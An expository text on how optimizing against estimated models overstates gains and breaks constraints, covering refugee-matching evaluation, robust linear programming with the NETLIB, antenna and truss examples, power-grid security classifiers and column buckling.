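Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the sudden drop is artificial. They needed it because the example has only one dimension, and they argue that a model with many variables has much more room for small regions where the error is large.

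In the other case the model can represent the truth exactly. Refugees go to location A or location B, and almost all the past ones went to B. In either location, a refugee's outcome is bx plus noise, where x is a personal characteristic that averages zero. The analyst fits a model with one coefficient for x and a second that is added to it only in location B. Because nearly all the data come from B, the analyst can estimate the sum of the two coefficients well, but each one separately only very imprecisely.

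To keep the estimates stable, the analyst uses ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty is smallest when the two coefficients are equal, so the fit sets both to b/2 instead of b and 0. The predicted outcome is correct in B, at bx, but only half as large in A, at bx/2. For anyone with a negative x, the model therefore predicts a better outcome in A than in B. The optimizer sends those people to A and predicts an average gain of about 0.2b, but the true gain is zero.

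A model fitted to new data would split the coefficient in the same way and appear to confirm the false gain. In the formal proof, the prediction error goes to zero as the sample grows, but the false gain does not. The proof requires the share of refugees going to location A to shrink as the sample grows. If that share stayed fixed, enough data would eventually separate the two coefficients.

The regret is the full 100 in the straight-line case but zero in the refugee case, where every assignment is equally good and the whole predicted gain is disappointment. Ridge regression is also a kind of shrinkage, since its estimate is the posterior mean under a normal prior centred on zero for each coefficient. Under that prior, a difference between the locations is quite plausible, but this example has none, so the objection about priors applies here as well.

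### Refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues then tested a realistic problem, the assignment of refugees to American cities. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed making these assignments with a model that predicts where each person is most likely to find work. That paper and a later one by Narges Ahani and colleagues used model-based evaluation and reported employment gains of 22% to 75%.

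The simulation copies the published setting, with 43 locations, 33,000 past refugees for training and 1,000 new ones to place. But it sets each refugee's chance of finding work to the average of a personal score and a location score. Some people find work more easily and some cities have more jobs, but no one is especially suited to any particular city. Because every location fills its quota, every matching has the same expected number of refugees who find work, so the true gain from matching is zero.

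The evaluation showed a false gain of around 60% with gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 paper. Two other types of model gave smaller false gains, though their order changed under other simulation settings. Bastani and colleagues also tried Ahani's check, which scores the assignment with models trained on resampled versions of the training data. The check reduced the false gain for the boosted trees, but a large one remained, and it did not help at all for a penalized logistic regression.

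They recommend inverse probability weighting instead. This method uses only the refugees whose actual placement matches the proposed one, and weights each by one over the probability of that placement. If 2% of refugees went to a certain city, each match there counts as 50 people. The method uses real outcomes instead of predictions, so prediction errors can't inflate the estimate.

However, it requires that past placements involved chance, with known or well-estimated probabilities, and that every proposed placement was possible. The refugees in the evaluation must also be separate from those whose data trained the model. Above all, it needs a lot of data. If 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 refugees in 1,000 would have an actual placement that matched the proposed one. An augmented version starts from a model's predictions and uses the matches to correct them. It stays unbiased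 even if the model is bad, and a good model makes it less noisy.

Bastani and colleagues describe a middle range where there are enough data to fit a convincing model but too few to check the gains it predicts. Refugee matching seems to be in that range, judging by Bansak, Paulson and colleagues' reply, *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026). They re-evaluated the original 2018 assignments for a group in which 33.7% had found work. The model-based estimate of the gain was 13.2 percentage points. Inverse probability weighting gave 14.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8, and the augmented version gave 9.6, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6. Across their other data and settings, most of the intervals excluded zero, but one estimate was as low as 1.6 points.

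Bansak and colleagues conclude that the curse did not produce their original results. The evidence favours a real gain, but its size is very uncertain. They suggest that their models may have understated the differences between locations, which would make the predicted gains too small. Regularization (the use of penalties like the one in ridge regression) can evidently push the error in either direction. Model-based evaluation is still unreliable as a method, because in the simulation it showed a gain of similar size where none existed.

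### Estimating the bias directly

In some problems, every past observation can be used to score every possible plan. For example, a shop that knows last month's demand can work out what any stock level would have cost. In these problems, the overestimate comes from using the same data to choose the plan and to score it. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) derive a formula for its size in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*.

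Suppose a shop forecasts daily demand with a single number, and its cost each day is the square of the error. It has records for 20 days, and demand has a variance of 100. The forecast with the lowest total cost over those days is the average of the recorded demand. On average, this forecast appears to cost 95 a day when scored on the same 20 days, but it will cost 105 a day on new days. The first figure is too low because each recorded day pulled the forecast towards its own demand and was then used to score it.

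The criterion measures this self-influence. For each observation, it multiplies two quantities, how far the observation moves the decision and how steeply the observation's cost changes with the decision. It then averages these products, divides by the number of observations and reverses the sign. For the shop, a day with demand d moves the decision x in proportion to d − x, and the slope of that day's cost is 2(x − d). The product averages −200, so the correction is 200/20, or 10, which equals the gap between 95 and 105.

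Cross-validation can estimate the same gap. It repeatedly leaves out some data, chooses a plan with the rest, and scores that plan on the data left out. Leaving out one observation at a time means solving the problem once per observation. Leaving out large batches instead is quicker, but each plan is then chosen with less data and looks worse than the final one will be. The criterion requires solving the problem only once. When Iyengar and colleagues tuned a 40-asset portfolio with 100 observations, the criterion tracked the true cost closely enough to find the best setting, while the raw average was too low and five-batch cross-validation was too high.

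The criterion cannot supply missing outcomes, so it would not have settled the refugee dispute. It also requires an objective that curves smoothly around the best plan. Linear programs like the farm problem fail this condition because their solutions jump from one corner of the feasible set to another. Iyengar and colleagues have to smooth the objective before the formula applies to them.

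## Why the best plan sits on a constraint, and what an error there does

The farm's solutions jump from corner to corner because the farm's problem is a linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are all straight-line formulas. If a linear program has a best plan and its feasible set has a corner, then at least one best plan is at a corner. Several constraints bind at a corner, and even a small optimistic error in any of them makes the plan infeasible.

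### Why some corner is always best

An example with two variables shows why the best plan sits on a constraint. Suppose we maximize 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 3, with neither x nor y negative. The plan (1, 1) is worth 5 and has slack in every constraint. A unit of x adds 3 and a unit of y adds 2, so increasing both improves the plan until a constraint binds. If x grows by 3 for every 2 that y grows, the plan reaches the line x + y = 4 at (2.2, 1.8), where it is worth 10.2. From there x can grow only if y shrinks by the same amount. Swapping a unit of y for a unit of x gains 3 and loses 2, so the plan keeps improving until x reaches 3. The plan is then (3, 1), worth 11, and no further move improves it. The other corners, (0, 0), (3, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 3), are worth 0, 9, 9 and 6.

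This walk works in any linear program because the objective has the same slope everywhere, so a direction that improves the objective at the start keeps improving it until the next constraint. Each newly binding constraint removes one direction of free movement, so with n variables the walk ends at a corner where at least n constraints bind. Other plans can tie with the corner. If the objective were 3x + 3y, every plan on the edge between (3, 1) and (1, 3) would be worth 12.

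Some of the binding constraints at a corner may be harmless. In MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, a worked example from the manual of a commercial solver, a company makes two drugs from two raw materials. The best plan buys 438.789 kg of the second raw material, makes 17.552 units of the first drug, and sets the other two quantities to zero, for a profit of 8.8%. The two zeros come from binding constraints that quantities cannot be negative, which contain no data and so cannot be wrong. The plan also uses all of the active agent in the raw material, which it assumes is exactly 0.02 grams per kilogram. If the true content is even slightly lower, the company cannot make 17.552 units.

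If the objective is curved, the best plan can lie inside the feasible set instead of on a constraint. Suppose high throughput wastes energy, so that the plant's profit at q tonnes an hour is 170q − q². Profit then peaks at 85 tonnes, below the pressure limit of 100, and the best plan is the same whether the model puts that limit at 97 or 103. Small errors in locating the peak also lose little profit, because the curve is flat there. Running at 86 instead of 85 lowers profit from 7,225 to 7,224. But if the pressure limit were 80, profit would still be rising there, and the best plan would be on the constraint.

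A plan that touches no constraint can be best only where the objective has zero slope in every direction, since otherwise a small change would improve it. Weight, cost and throughput seldom have such a point within the range an engineer considers. For example, making a bracket lighter improves it until it is too weak. *Reliability Based Design Optimization with Equality Constraints* (2007) states that ignoring uncertainty in engineering design usually produces a plan at the constraint limits, with almost no room for modelling errors or imperfect manufacturing.

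### What each limit is worth

No feasible plan beats (3, 1). The objective 3x + 2y equals 2(x + y) + x. The first constraint caps x + y at 4 and the second caps x at 3, so the objective cannot exceed 2 × 4 + 3 = 11.

The proof uses the first constraint twice, the second once and the limit on y not at all. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 are the constraints' multipliers, and each is the rate at which the best attainable value changes as its limit moves:

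| Constraint | Slack at (3, 1) | Multiplier | Best value if the limit is 0.1 lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x + y ≤ 4 | 0 | 2 | 10.8 |
| x ≤ 3 | 0 | 1 | 10.9 |
| y ≤ 3 | 2 | 0 | 11 |

These rates hold only over a range. The first multiplier stays at 2 while the limit on x + y is between 3 and 6. Beyond that range, a different set of constraints binds.

Suppose the model sets the first limit at 4 but the true limit is 3.9. The optimizer returns (3, 1), which exceeds the true limit by 0.1. If the true limit is 4.1, the plan is feasible but misses a gain of 0.2. An error in the limit on y matters only if the true limit is below 1, so that the error exceeds the slack of 2. If the true limit were 2.5 or 50, (3, 1) would still be feasible and optimal. An analyst with time to measure one limit more carefully should therefore choose a binding one. For the same reason, a model's average accuracy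 over all its constraints is a poor guide to whether its best plan is feasible.

The multipliers also give the loss in value from adding a margin to each limit. Tightening all three limits by 0.1 moves the best plan to (2.9, 1) and lowers its value by 0.3, to 10.7. The first margin accounts for 0.2 of that loss, the second for 0.1, and the third for none.

A multiplier, however, measures the value lost to a constraint, not the risk of violating it. If a constraint has no slack, an error in its limit can make the plan infeasible, whether or not its multiplier is zero. For example, suppose we add the constraint x + 2y ≤ 5, which the plan (3, 1) meets exactly. Loosening it gains nothing, because the other two constraints already keep the best plan at (3, 1). But if the true limit is 4.9, that plan is infeasible.

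### Running at an estimated limit

In the original version of the plant, where profit always rises with throughput, the model's best plan is to run at the estimated limit. Half of the estimates are above the true limit of 100, so the plant exceeds that limit half the time.

A better model would make overshoots smaller but no less frequent. If the standard deviation were 0.4 instead of 4, the average overshoot (counting safe occasions as zero) would fall from 1.6 tonnes to 0.16, but half of all estimates would still be too high. When the limit is sharp, a small overshoot does as much harm as a large one, so the reduction doesn't help.

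A test on randomly drawn plans would miss the problem almost entirely. A throughput drawn at random between 0 and the estimated limit exceeds the true limit only if the estimate is too high and the draw falls between the two limits, which happens about 1.5% of the time. With the same model, the plan the optimizer returns fails 50% of the time.

Lam and Qian describe the same problem for any constraint that an analyst estimates from data. The optimizer will probably return a plan on the edge of the estimated feasible set, and that plan is infeasible whenever the estimate there is too high. A plan in the interior may avoid this problem, but the analyst does not know in advance where the best plan will be.

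The plan is less likely to be feasible when more estimated limits bind. At (3, 1) two limits bind. If each is an estimate with an independent error that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors are small enough that the same two limits always bind, the plan satisfies both true limits only one time in four. This problem can't be seen in the average profit forecast. The model's best value is 11 plus twice the first error plus the second, which averages 11, so the forecast is unbiased. With k such limits, the plan satisfies all of them with probability 1 in 2ᵏ, or about one time in a thousand for ten limits.

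All the limits are more likely to hold when the errors are positively correlated. If every pair of normal errors has a correlation of 0.5, the probability that all k limits hold is 1/(k + 1), so ten limits all hold one time in eleven. If the errors are identical, the probability is one half, as it is for a single limit.

The plant is safer when several limits apply to the same quantity. Suppose the vessel has a pressure limit and a temperature limit, both of which truly allow 100 tonnes, and the operator has an independent estimate of each. The plant runs at the lower estimate, which is too high only if both estimates are too high, and that happens one time in four. The 1 in 2ᵏ rule applies instead when each limit constrains a different part of the plan.

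### Choosing the setting with the highest estimated limit

Now suppose the plant has ten interchangeable settings, such as ten ways of routing flow through its pipes. Each can carry up to 100 tonnes an hour, and the operator has an independent estimate of each limit, again with a standard deviation of 4. The operator chooses the setting with the highest estimated limit and runs the plant at that estimate.

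The plant stays within the true limit only if all ten estimates are 100 or less, which happens one time in 1,024. The highest of ten estimates averages 1.54 standard deviations above the truth, so the average overshoot is about 6 tonnes. Overestimating a plan's value would only disappoint the operator, but overestimating the limit leads the operator to run the vessel above its true limit.

A margin designed for one setting is too small for ten. If the operator subtracts 1.645 standard deviations, or 6.6 tonnes, from a single estimate, the plant breaks the limit 5% of the time. With ten settings, all ten errors have to be below 6.6 tonnes. The probability of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the plant breaks the limit about 40% of the time.

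| Settings compared | Violations with no margin | Violations with a margin of 1.645 standard deviations | Margin that allows 5% violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 1.645 standard deviations (6.6 tonnes) |
| 2 | 75% | 10% | 1.95 (7.8 tonnes) |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 2.57 (10.3 tonnes) |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.4% | 3.28 (13.1 tonnes) |

Like the expected maximum, the needed margin grows slowly if the errors are normal and could grow much faster if they have heavy tails.

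These are worst cases in two respects. First, the settings are equally good, so the choice between them depends only on the errors. If one setting truly carried 130 tonnes and the others 100, the operator would almost always choose it, and the violation rates would fall back to 50% without a margin and 5% with one. Second, the errors are independent. If a faulty gauge shifted all ten estimates by the same amount, comparing them would not add to the risk.

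Comparing settings is still worthwhile if the margin is right. With ten settings and a margin of 2.57 standard deviations, the plant runs at 95.9 tonnes on average, compared with 93.4 for a single setting with its own 5% margin. The highest of ten estimates is biased but varies less than a single estimate, so after allowing for the bias, the operator has less scatter to guard against.

### Small errors in real linear programs

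The plant shows how often a limit breaks, but its violations are only a few per cent. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, optimization researchers at the Technion in Israel, found much larger violations in practical problems. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), they studied 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection of problems for testing solvers, most of them from real applications.

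One of them, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of quantities to be at least 23.387405. Most of the weights are numbers like −15.79081 and −84.644257, which probably describe particular machines or processes. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski assumed nobody knows such figures to more than three or four digits. They treated one weight as exact because it was 1, which looked like part of the problem's structure and not a measurement.

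The constraint binds at the solver's best plan. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found that if each uncertain weight were off by up to 0.1%, the sum could fall short by as much as 104.9, about 450% of the required amount. When they drew the errors independently and uniformly at random between −0.1% and 0.1%, the plan broke the constraint half the time and fell short by more than 150% of the required amount 18% of the time.

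A calculation with the solver's own plan shows where such large numbers come from. One term in the sum contributes about 104,958, and seven others together contribute about −104,935. The required 23.4 is the small difference between these large quantities, so an error of only 0.1% in the negative terms can amount to 104.9.

*Robust optimization*, a later survey by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), reports the 450% violation for errors of 0.01%. The 2000 paper has 0.1%, which must be right, because by the same calculation errors of 0.01% could shift the sum by only 10.5, or 45% of the requirement. The 2000 paper also gives a mean violation of 125%, which fits the average over the random draws in which the constraint fails. The average over all the draws would be about half that.

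Across all 90 problems in the collection, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski perturbed every coefficient by 0.01% except simple fractions and those in equality constraints, which they treated as exact. In 13 of the problems, the solver's plan then violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side, and in six of those by more than 100%. The largest violation was 210,000%, in PILOT4, which must come from a constraint other than number 372.

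77 of the 90 plans did not fail this badly. An error of one part in ten thousand is normally harmless, and the severe cases probably need something like PILOT4's near-cancellation. The study also relies on guesses about which coefficients were uncertain, since the files do not record where the numbers came from. But the other 14% are too many to dismiss as anomalies, and a user who looked only at the solver's output could not tell which group a problem belonged to.

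The random tests may understate the risk. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski perturbed the coefficients after the solver had chosen its plan, so the errors could not affect the choice. Constraint 372 therefore failed half the time, like the plant with a single setting. In practice, the errors are already in the data when the solver runs, so it is more likely to choose activities whose coefficients are wrong in the profitable direction, as in the plant with ten settings.

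### An antenna and a truss

The 2002 survey describes two design problems that went wrong even more dramatically. The first is to design an antenna made of 40 concentric rings lying flat. The designer assigns a weight to each ring, and the antenna's response in any direction is the weighted sum of the rings' responses. The response must be between 0.9 and 1 at angles from 77° to 90° above the plane of the rings. The objective is to minimize the largest response at angles from 0° to 70°.

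This becomes a linear program once the designer checks a finite list of angles. The designer adds a variable τ, requires the response at every low angle to be between −τ and τ, and minimizes τ. An error in the objective then becomes an error in these constraints, many of which bind at the best plan.

With the best weights, the largest unwanted response is 0.018. But each weight corresponds to a setting on a physical device, and nobody can set it perfectly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas in which each weight was off by a random amount of up to 0.1%. Across those antennas, the largest unwanted response ranged from 97 to 536. With errors of up to 2%, it ranged from 2,469 to 11,552.

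Cancellation must be responsible here too. If errors of at most 0.1% can change the response by over 500, then the separate contributions of the rings, ignoring their signs, must add up to over 500,000 at some angle. Without errors, they cancel to less than 0.02. The linear program did not penalize such weights, because in a model without errors, very large contributions that cancel to 0.02 are as good as small ones that add up to it.

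The second problem is a truss, a framework of thin bars that meet at nodes. The designer divides a fixed volume of material among possible bars on a 9-by-9 grid of nodes, with the leftmost nodes attached to a wall. The goal is to minimize compliance, a measure of how much the truss gives way under a specified load. If compliance is scaled so that the best design's is 1 under that load, a different load only 1% as large can produce a compliance of 17. Compliance grows with the square of the load, so a 1% load in the planned direction would produce only 0.0001.

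The truss is not a linear program, but its best design is still on the boundary, because most of the possible bars have zero volume. The optimizer removes any bar that does not help resist the planned load, since the stated objective counts it as wasted material. That bar might have been the only thing resisting a light push from the side. The model's error was leaving out small loads that every real structure is subject to.

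### The robust counterpart of a constraint

Robust optimization deals with this by requiring a plan to be feasible for every set of data within a stated range. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, designed it for hard constraints, which a plan must satisfy whatever the data turn out to be. Their example is a chemical plant that splits raw materials into components and recombines them into a product. The plant cannot use more of a component than the first stage produced, and it cannot make up a shortage by paying a penalty.

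Take a single constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b. The model has a nominal value āⱼ for each coefficient, and the true aⱼ could be up to δⱼ higher or lower. There are infinitely many possible sets of coefficients, and the plan has to satisfy the constraint for all of them. It is enough to check the worst set. If xⱼ is positive, the left side is largest when aⱼ is δⱼ too high, and if xⱼ is negative, when aⱼ is δⱼ too low. Either way the error adds δⱼ|xⱼ|. The infinitely many constraints are therefore equivalent to one, called the robust counterpart:

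ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + δ₁|x₁| + … + δₙ|xₙ| ≤ b

If b is also uncertain, by up to δ_b, the right side becomes b − δ_b. The standard way to remove the absolute values is to replace each |xⱼ| with a new variable yⱼ and require −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ. The problem is then a linear program with some extra variables, so an ordinary solver can handle it. A. L. Soyster studied problems of this kind in 1973.

In the example with the optimum at (3, 1), suppose both coefficients in x + y ≤ 4 could be off by 0.1. Since x and y are not negative, the robust counterpart is 1.1x + 1.1y ≤ 4, or x + y ≤ 3.64. The best plan moves to (3, 0.64), worth 10.27. The limit has in effect fallen by 0.36, and the loss of 0.73 matches the multiplier of 2.

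The sum of the δⱼ|xⱼ| is a margin whose size depends on the plan, which makes it suitable for problems like PILOT4. The solver's original plan would need a margin of 104.9 on constraint 372 because it relies on large quantities, while a plan that meets the requirement with smaller quantities needs much less. Robust optimization therefore penalizes plans that depend on large terms cancelling, whereas a fixed margin of, say, 5 on the same constraint would be the same for every plan.

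The worst case is often too pessimistic. If a hundred coefficients have independent errors, they will hardly ever all be wrong in the harmful direction at once. Suppose the error in aⱼ has mean zero and standard deviation σⱼ. For a plan chosen without knowledge of the errors, the left side of the constraint has a standard deviation of √(σ₁²x₁² + … + σₙ²xₙ²), and the analyst can require

ā₁x₁ + … + āₙxₙ + Ω√(σ₁²x₁² + … + σₙ²xₙ²) ≤ b

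where Ω sets the level of safety. This is also a robust counterpart. The worst case is now over an ellipsoid, the set of errors dⱼ for which the sum of (dⱼ/σⱼ)² is at most Ω². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of d₁x₁ + … + dₙxₙ over that set is exactly the term with the square root.

With normal errors, an Ω of 5.24 keeps the chance of violation below one in a million. Consider 100 quantities, each equal to 1, whose coefficients have independent errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. The first method needs a margin of 10 to cover every error at its worst. The sum of the errors has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the second method needs a margin of only about 3. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski warn that the second method is suitable only if there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and do not have heavy tails. It also loses its advantage if the coefficients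 share an error, since shared errors add up instead of partly cancelling.

### What robustness cost

For the NETLIB problems, protection was nearly free. Robust plans that could withstand errors of 0.1% in the uncertain coefficients never gave up more than 1% of the objective. The design problems show a larger range of costs:

| Design | As planned | With errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antenna, ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 |
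| Antenna, robust with an ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.0653 to 0.0657 |
| Antenna, robust with intervals | 0.110 | 0.1095 to 0.1099 |
| Truss, ordinary optimum | 1.000 | over 3,360 |
| Truss, robust | 1.002 | 1.003 |

The antenna figures are the largest unwanted response, with errors of up to 0.1% in each weight. The truss figures are compliance. The last column is the worst case over an ellipsoid of loads that contains the planned load and every load up to a tenth of its size at the 12 nodes that the ordinary design uses. Lower is better in both problems.

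The robust truss is only 0.2% worse than the ordinary one under the planned load. The robust antennas are nominally 3.6 and 6 times worse than the ordinary design, but that comparison uses a response of 0.018, which no antenna could have achieved once built. The robust designs also withstood larger errors than they were built for. With errors of 2%, twenty times the design level, the unwanted response of the ellipsoid version stayed below 0.072, and its main response left the permitted band by no more than 0.009.

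Protection against error sacrifices little of the objective in these problems because there seem to be many plans almost as good as the best one, and most of them do not depend on delicate cancellation. An ordinary optimizer selects the best plan even if it is only a fraction of a per cent better and extremely sensitive to error, because the problem does not include sensitivity. The sacrifice will not be small everywhere. The plant has only one dial, so every tonne of margin reduces throughput by a tonne.

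Protection can also be impossible. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give an example in which two nonnegative quantities, x₁ and x₂, must add up to 1 and satisfy ax₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + (2 − a)x₂ ≥ 1, where a could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. Someone who learns a before choosing can always find a feasible plan: (0, 1) if a is below 1, and (1, 0) if a is above 1. But no single plan works in both cases, so the robust problem has no solution.

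Making the range of errors large enough to be safe can worsen the objective much more than necessary. Lam and Qian consider a constraint whose coefficients are independent standard normal variables. A common method is to protect against every set of coefficients in an ellipsoid that contains the true ones 95% of the time. The ellipsoid's radius grows with the square root of the number of coefficients and is about 11.2 for 100 of them. But a plan chosen without knowledge of the coefficients needs a radius of only 1.645 to satisfy the constraint 95% of the time, however many coefficients there are.

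The smaller figure is right for the antenna, where the errors arise after the designer has chosen the weights. It isn't safe when the errors are in the optimizer's data, for the same reason that 1.645 was too small for the plant with ten settings. The larger figure covers every plan, including whichever one the errors lead the optimizer to choose, but it is usually larger than the returned plan needs.

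In all these cases, somebody has to decide in advance which errors the range should include. The robust truss can withstand small loads from any direction at its 12 nodes because the designers included those loads in the ellipsoid. They did not include the buckling of slender bars, and the robust counterpart does not protect against errors outside the set.

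## Why models are least accurate near their limits

In the plant, the error in the estimated limit had the same spread whatever throughput the operator considered, and the harm came from optimizing against that estimate. Many real models are also less accurate near a limit than elsewhere, even when the plan is chosen without the model. Data near the limit are often sparse, data from beyond it may not exist, and the system may start to behave differently. Optimization can worsen this last problem, because an optimized structure may behave less like its model than an ordinary one does.

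### A fitted line far from its data

Suppose an engineer measures the pressure in a vessel at n different throughputs and fits a straight line. Each measurement contains independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. If the true relationship is a straight line, the variance of the line's prediction at throughput x, as given in Carnegie Mellon University's *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015), is

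(σ²/n) × (1 + (x − x̄)²/s²)

where x̄ is the average of the measured throughputs and s² is their variance.

The two terms come from two kinds of error in the fitted line. The whole line can be too high or too low, which adds σ²/n to the variance everywhere. A wrong slope tilts the line about x̄, so the error it causes is zero at x̄ and grows in proportion to the distance from x̄.

Take 100 measurements evenly spaced between −1 and 1. Their average is 0 and their variance is about 1/3, so the standard error of the prediction is 0.1σ × √(1 + 3x²):

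| Position | x | Standard error, as a fraction of the noise σ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centre of the data | 0 | 0.10 |
| Edge of the data | 1 | 0.20 |
| Twice that distance | 2 | 0.36 |
| Three times that distance | 3 | 0.53 |

If the plant's records are spread evenly from 40 to 80 tonnes an hour, the limit of 100 is at x = 2, and the model's standard error is 3.6 times as large there as at 60. Collecting more data over the same range reduces the error slowly. Reducing the standard error at x = 3 from 0.53σ to 0.1σ would take 2,800 measurements instead of the original 100. Taking half of the original 100 at each end of the range would reduce it to 0.32σ without adding any measurements.

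With several inputs, a plan can be far from the data even when every input is within its usual range. If ten uncorrelated inputs are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, the standard error is still 0.1σ at the centre but about 0.56σ at a corner, where every input is at one end of its range and where optimizers of linear problems find their solutions.

The formula also assumes that the true relationship is a straight line, so the standard error measures the effect of noise but not the error from fitting the wrong shape. An example from Carnegie Mellon University predicts deaths in Chicago from the temperature, using thousands of observations. The error bands are narrow and widen away from the average temperature, as they should. But they don't widen enough to include a more flexible curve fitted to the same data, which suggests that the line makes systematic errors on hot days.

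A flexible model can be inaccurate near the edges even when the data contain no noise. The curve 1/(1 + 25x²) has a single peak of 1 at x = 0 and falls to 0.04 at x = ±1. The tenth-degree polynomial through 11 evenly spaced points on the curve, from x = −1 to x = 1, stays within 0.12 of the curve between −0.5 and 0.5. Near x = 0.94, however, the polynomial rises to 1.96, while the curve is at 0.04. An optimizer using the polynomial to find the peak would choose 0.94, one of the worst points available. Crowding the 11 points toward the two ends, in the right pattern, reduces the largest error to about 0.11.

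### Data from beyond a dangerous limit

Engineers can often choose where to take measurements, but they can't safely test loads that might burst the vessel. A careful operator's records therefore contain no hours above 100 tonnes, and probably few above 95. If the plant has run for 1,000 hours at 80 tonnes without a failure, the failure rate at 80 is probably under 0.3% an hour, but those hours provide almost no evidence about the rate at 105. The 0.3% bound holds because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in 1,000 hours over 95% of the time.

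Historical records from electricity grids also contain too few abnormal cases to train a model well. A grid operator needs to know whether the grid would settle after a disturbance. Simulating every operating point takes too long, so engineers train classifiers to sort points into secure and insecure. *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems* (2018) finds the historical records unsuitable for training because they contain "very few abnormal situations", and *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment* (2024) reports the same problem.

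The usual solution is to simulate the missing points, which requires choosing where to put them. In *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of choosing them on two standard test grids, one with 39 connection points (called buses) and one with 162. They counted an operating point as secure if it respected limits such as those on voltage and line flow, and if its slowest-fading oscillation had a damping ratio of at least 3%. They trained decision trees on sets of 10,000 points. One set covered the whole range of operating points evenly, while in another about 80% of the points had a damping ratio within a quarter of a percentage point of the 3% boundary.

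The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier calls an insecure point secure or a secure point insecure:

| Training points | Test points | 39-bus grid | 162-bus grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spread | Evenly spread | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Evenly spread | Near the boundary | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Mostly near the boundary | Evenly spread | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Mostly near the boundary | Near the boundary | 0.77 | 0.72 |

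An overall score of 0.98 is nearly irrelevant to anyone who plans to operate at the boundary. So few evenly spread test points fall near the boundary (about 3% in the initial samples) that errors there barely lower the score. If half of the boundary points are secure, a classifier could score 0.67 there by calling every point secure.

Part of the drop is unavoidable, because a tiny error near any dividing line can put a point on the wrong side. The errors of the boundary-trained trees also cluster there. The boundary test points came from the same procedure as the boundary training points, which probably inflates the results in the last row. Still, the 162-bus score rose from 0.42 to 0.72 on identical test points when only the training data changed, so a lack of data must account for much of the original weakness. Balance also matters. When Giraud and colleagues retrained on a boundary-heavy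 set with equal numbers of secure and insecure points, the boundary score was 0.85, compared with 0.59 for an unbalanced set from the same source.

The trees were not part of an optimization, but an optimizer would have chosen points in the region where the trees performed worst. Giraud and colleagues set the threshold at 3% because the cheapest feasible way to run either grid at 80% of its nominal load had a damping ratio just above 3%.

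How well simulation fills the gap in the records depends on how accurately the simulator represents the grid. The 2018 method can find nearly all the operating points around the simulator's boundary, 10 to 20 times faster than an older sampling technique. But if the simulator puts the boundary in the wrong place, a classifier trained on those points will too.

### A column that bends faster and faster

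Many systems behave differently near their limits than they do elsewhere, which makes thin and missing data more of a problem. A compressed column illustrates why behavior changes near a limit.

No real column is perfectly straight. A load on top of a slightly bowed column bends it further, and the extra bow gives the load more leverage, which bends it further still. Let r be the load divided by the critical load, at which a perfectly straight column would buckle. Each round of bending adds r times the previous round, so the initial bow grows by a factor of 1 + r + r² + r³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − r). The same factor follows from the formula in Bushnell's overview *Shell Buckling* (2011).

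Suppose an engineer measures the bow with no load and at half the critical load, and draws a straight line through the two results:

| Load, as a share of critical | True bow, as a multiple of the initial bow | Straight line's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.9 |

Up to half the critical load, the line is off by at most 0.17 and errs on the safe side, so it would pass any test in that range. At 95% of the critical load, it predicts 2.9, but the true value is 20.

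If a design rule allows a bow of up to 2.8 times the initial one, the line permits loads up to 90% of critical. The true limit is 64%, and at 90% the bow is 10 times the initial one. An optimizer maximizing the column's load will choose 90%. Adding a third measurement at a quarter of the critical load and fitting a quadratic barely helps, since the quadratic predicts a bow of only 4.0 times the initial one at 95%.

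Knowing the mechanism helps far more than extra data. The reciprocal of the bow's growth factor is 1 − r, where r is the load divided by the critical load. This is a straight line, so an engineer can plot it and find the critical load from the original two measurements. Extrapolation is safe here for someone who knows the right formula, but the measurements up to half load would not have shown that a straight line was the wrong formula for the bow itself.

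The formula eventually fails too, because it comes from a linear theory that does not cover what happens after buckling. Bushnell describes several possibilities. Columns and flat plates can hold their load after they buckle, or even carry slightly more. Thin cylinders under end load and thin spheres under outside pressure lose strength as soon as they start to buckle, so small dents can make them collapse far below the critical load. A lattice dome in Bucharest failed at an estimated 40% of the load that theory gave for a perfect dome. (Changes of regime like this also matter in Manheim and Garrabrant's account of Goodhart's law.)

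### How optimization removes protective slack

A designer has a fixed amount of metal for an upright, thin-walled tube that must carry a load. A wider tube is harder to bow, but its wall is thinner and wrinkles more easily. If R is the radius divided by the best radius, and loads are percentages of the best attainable strength, the tube bows at 100R² and wrinkles at 100/R². The predicted strength is the smaller of the two, so it is greatest where they are equal, at R = 1.

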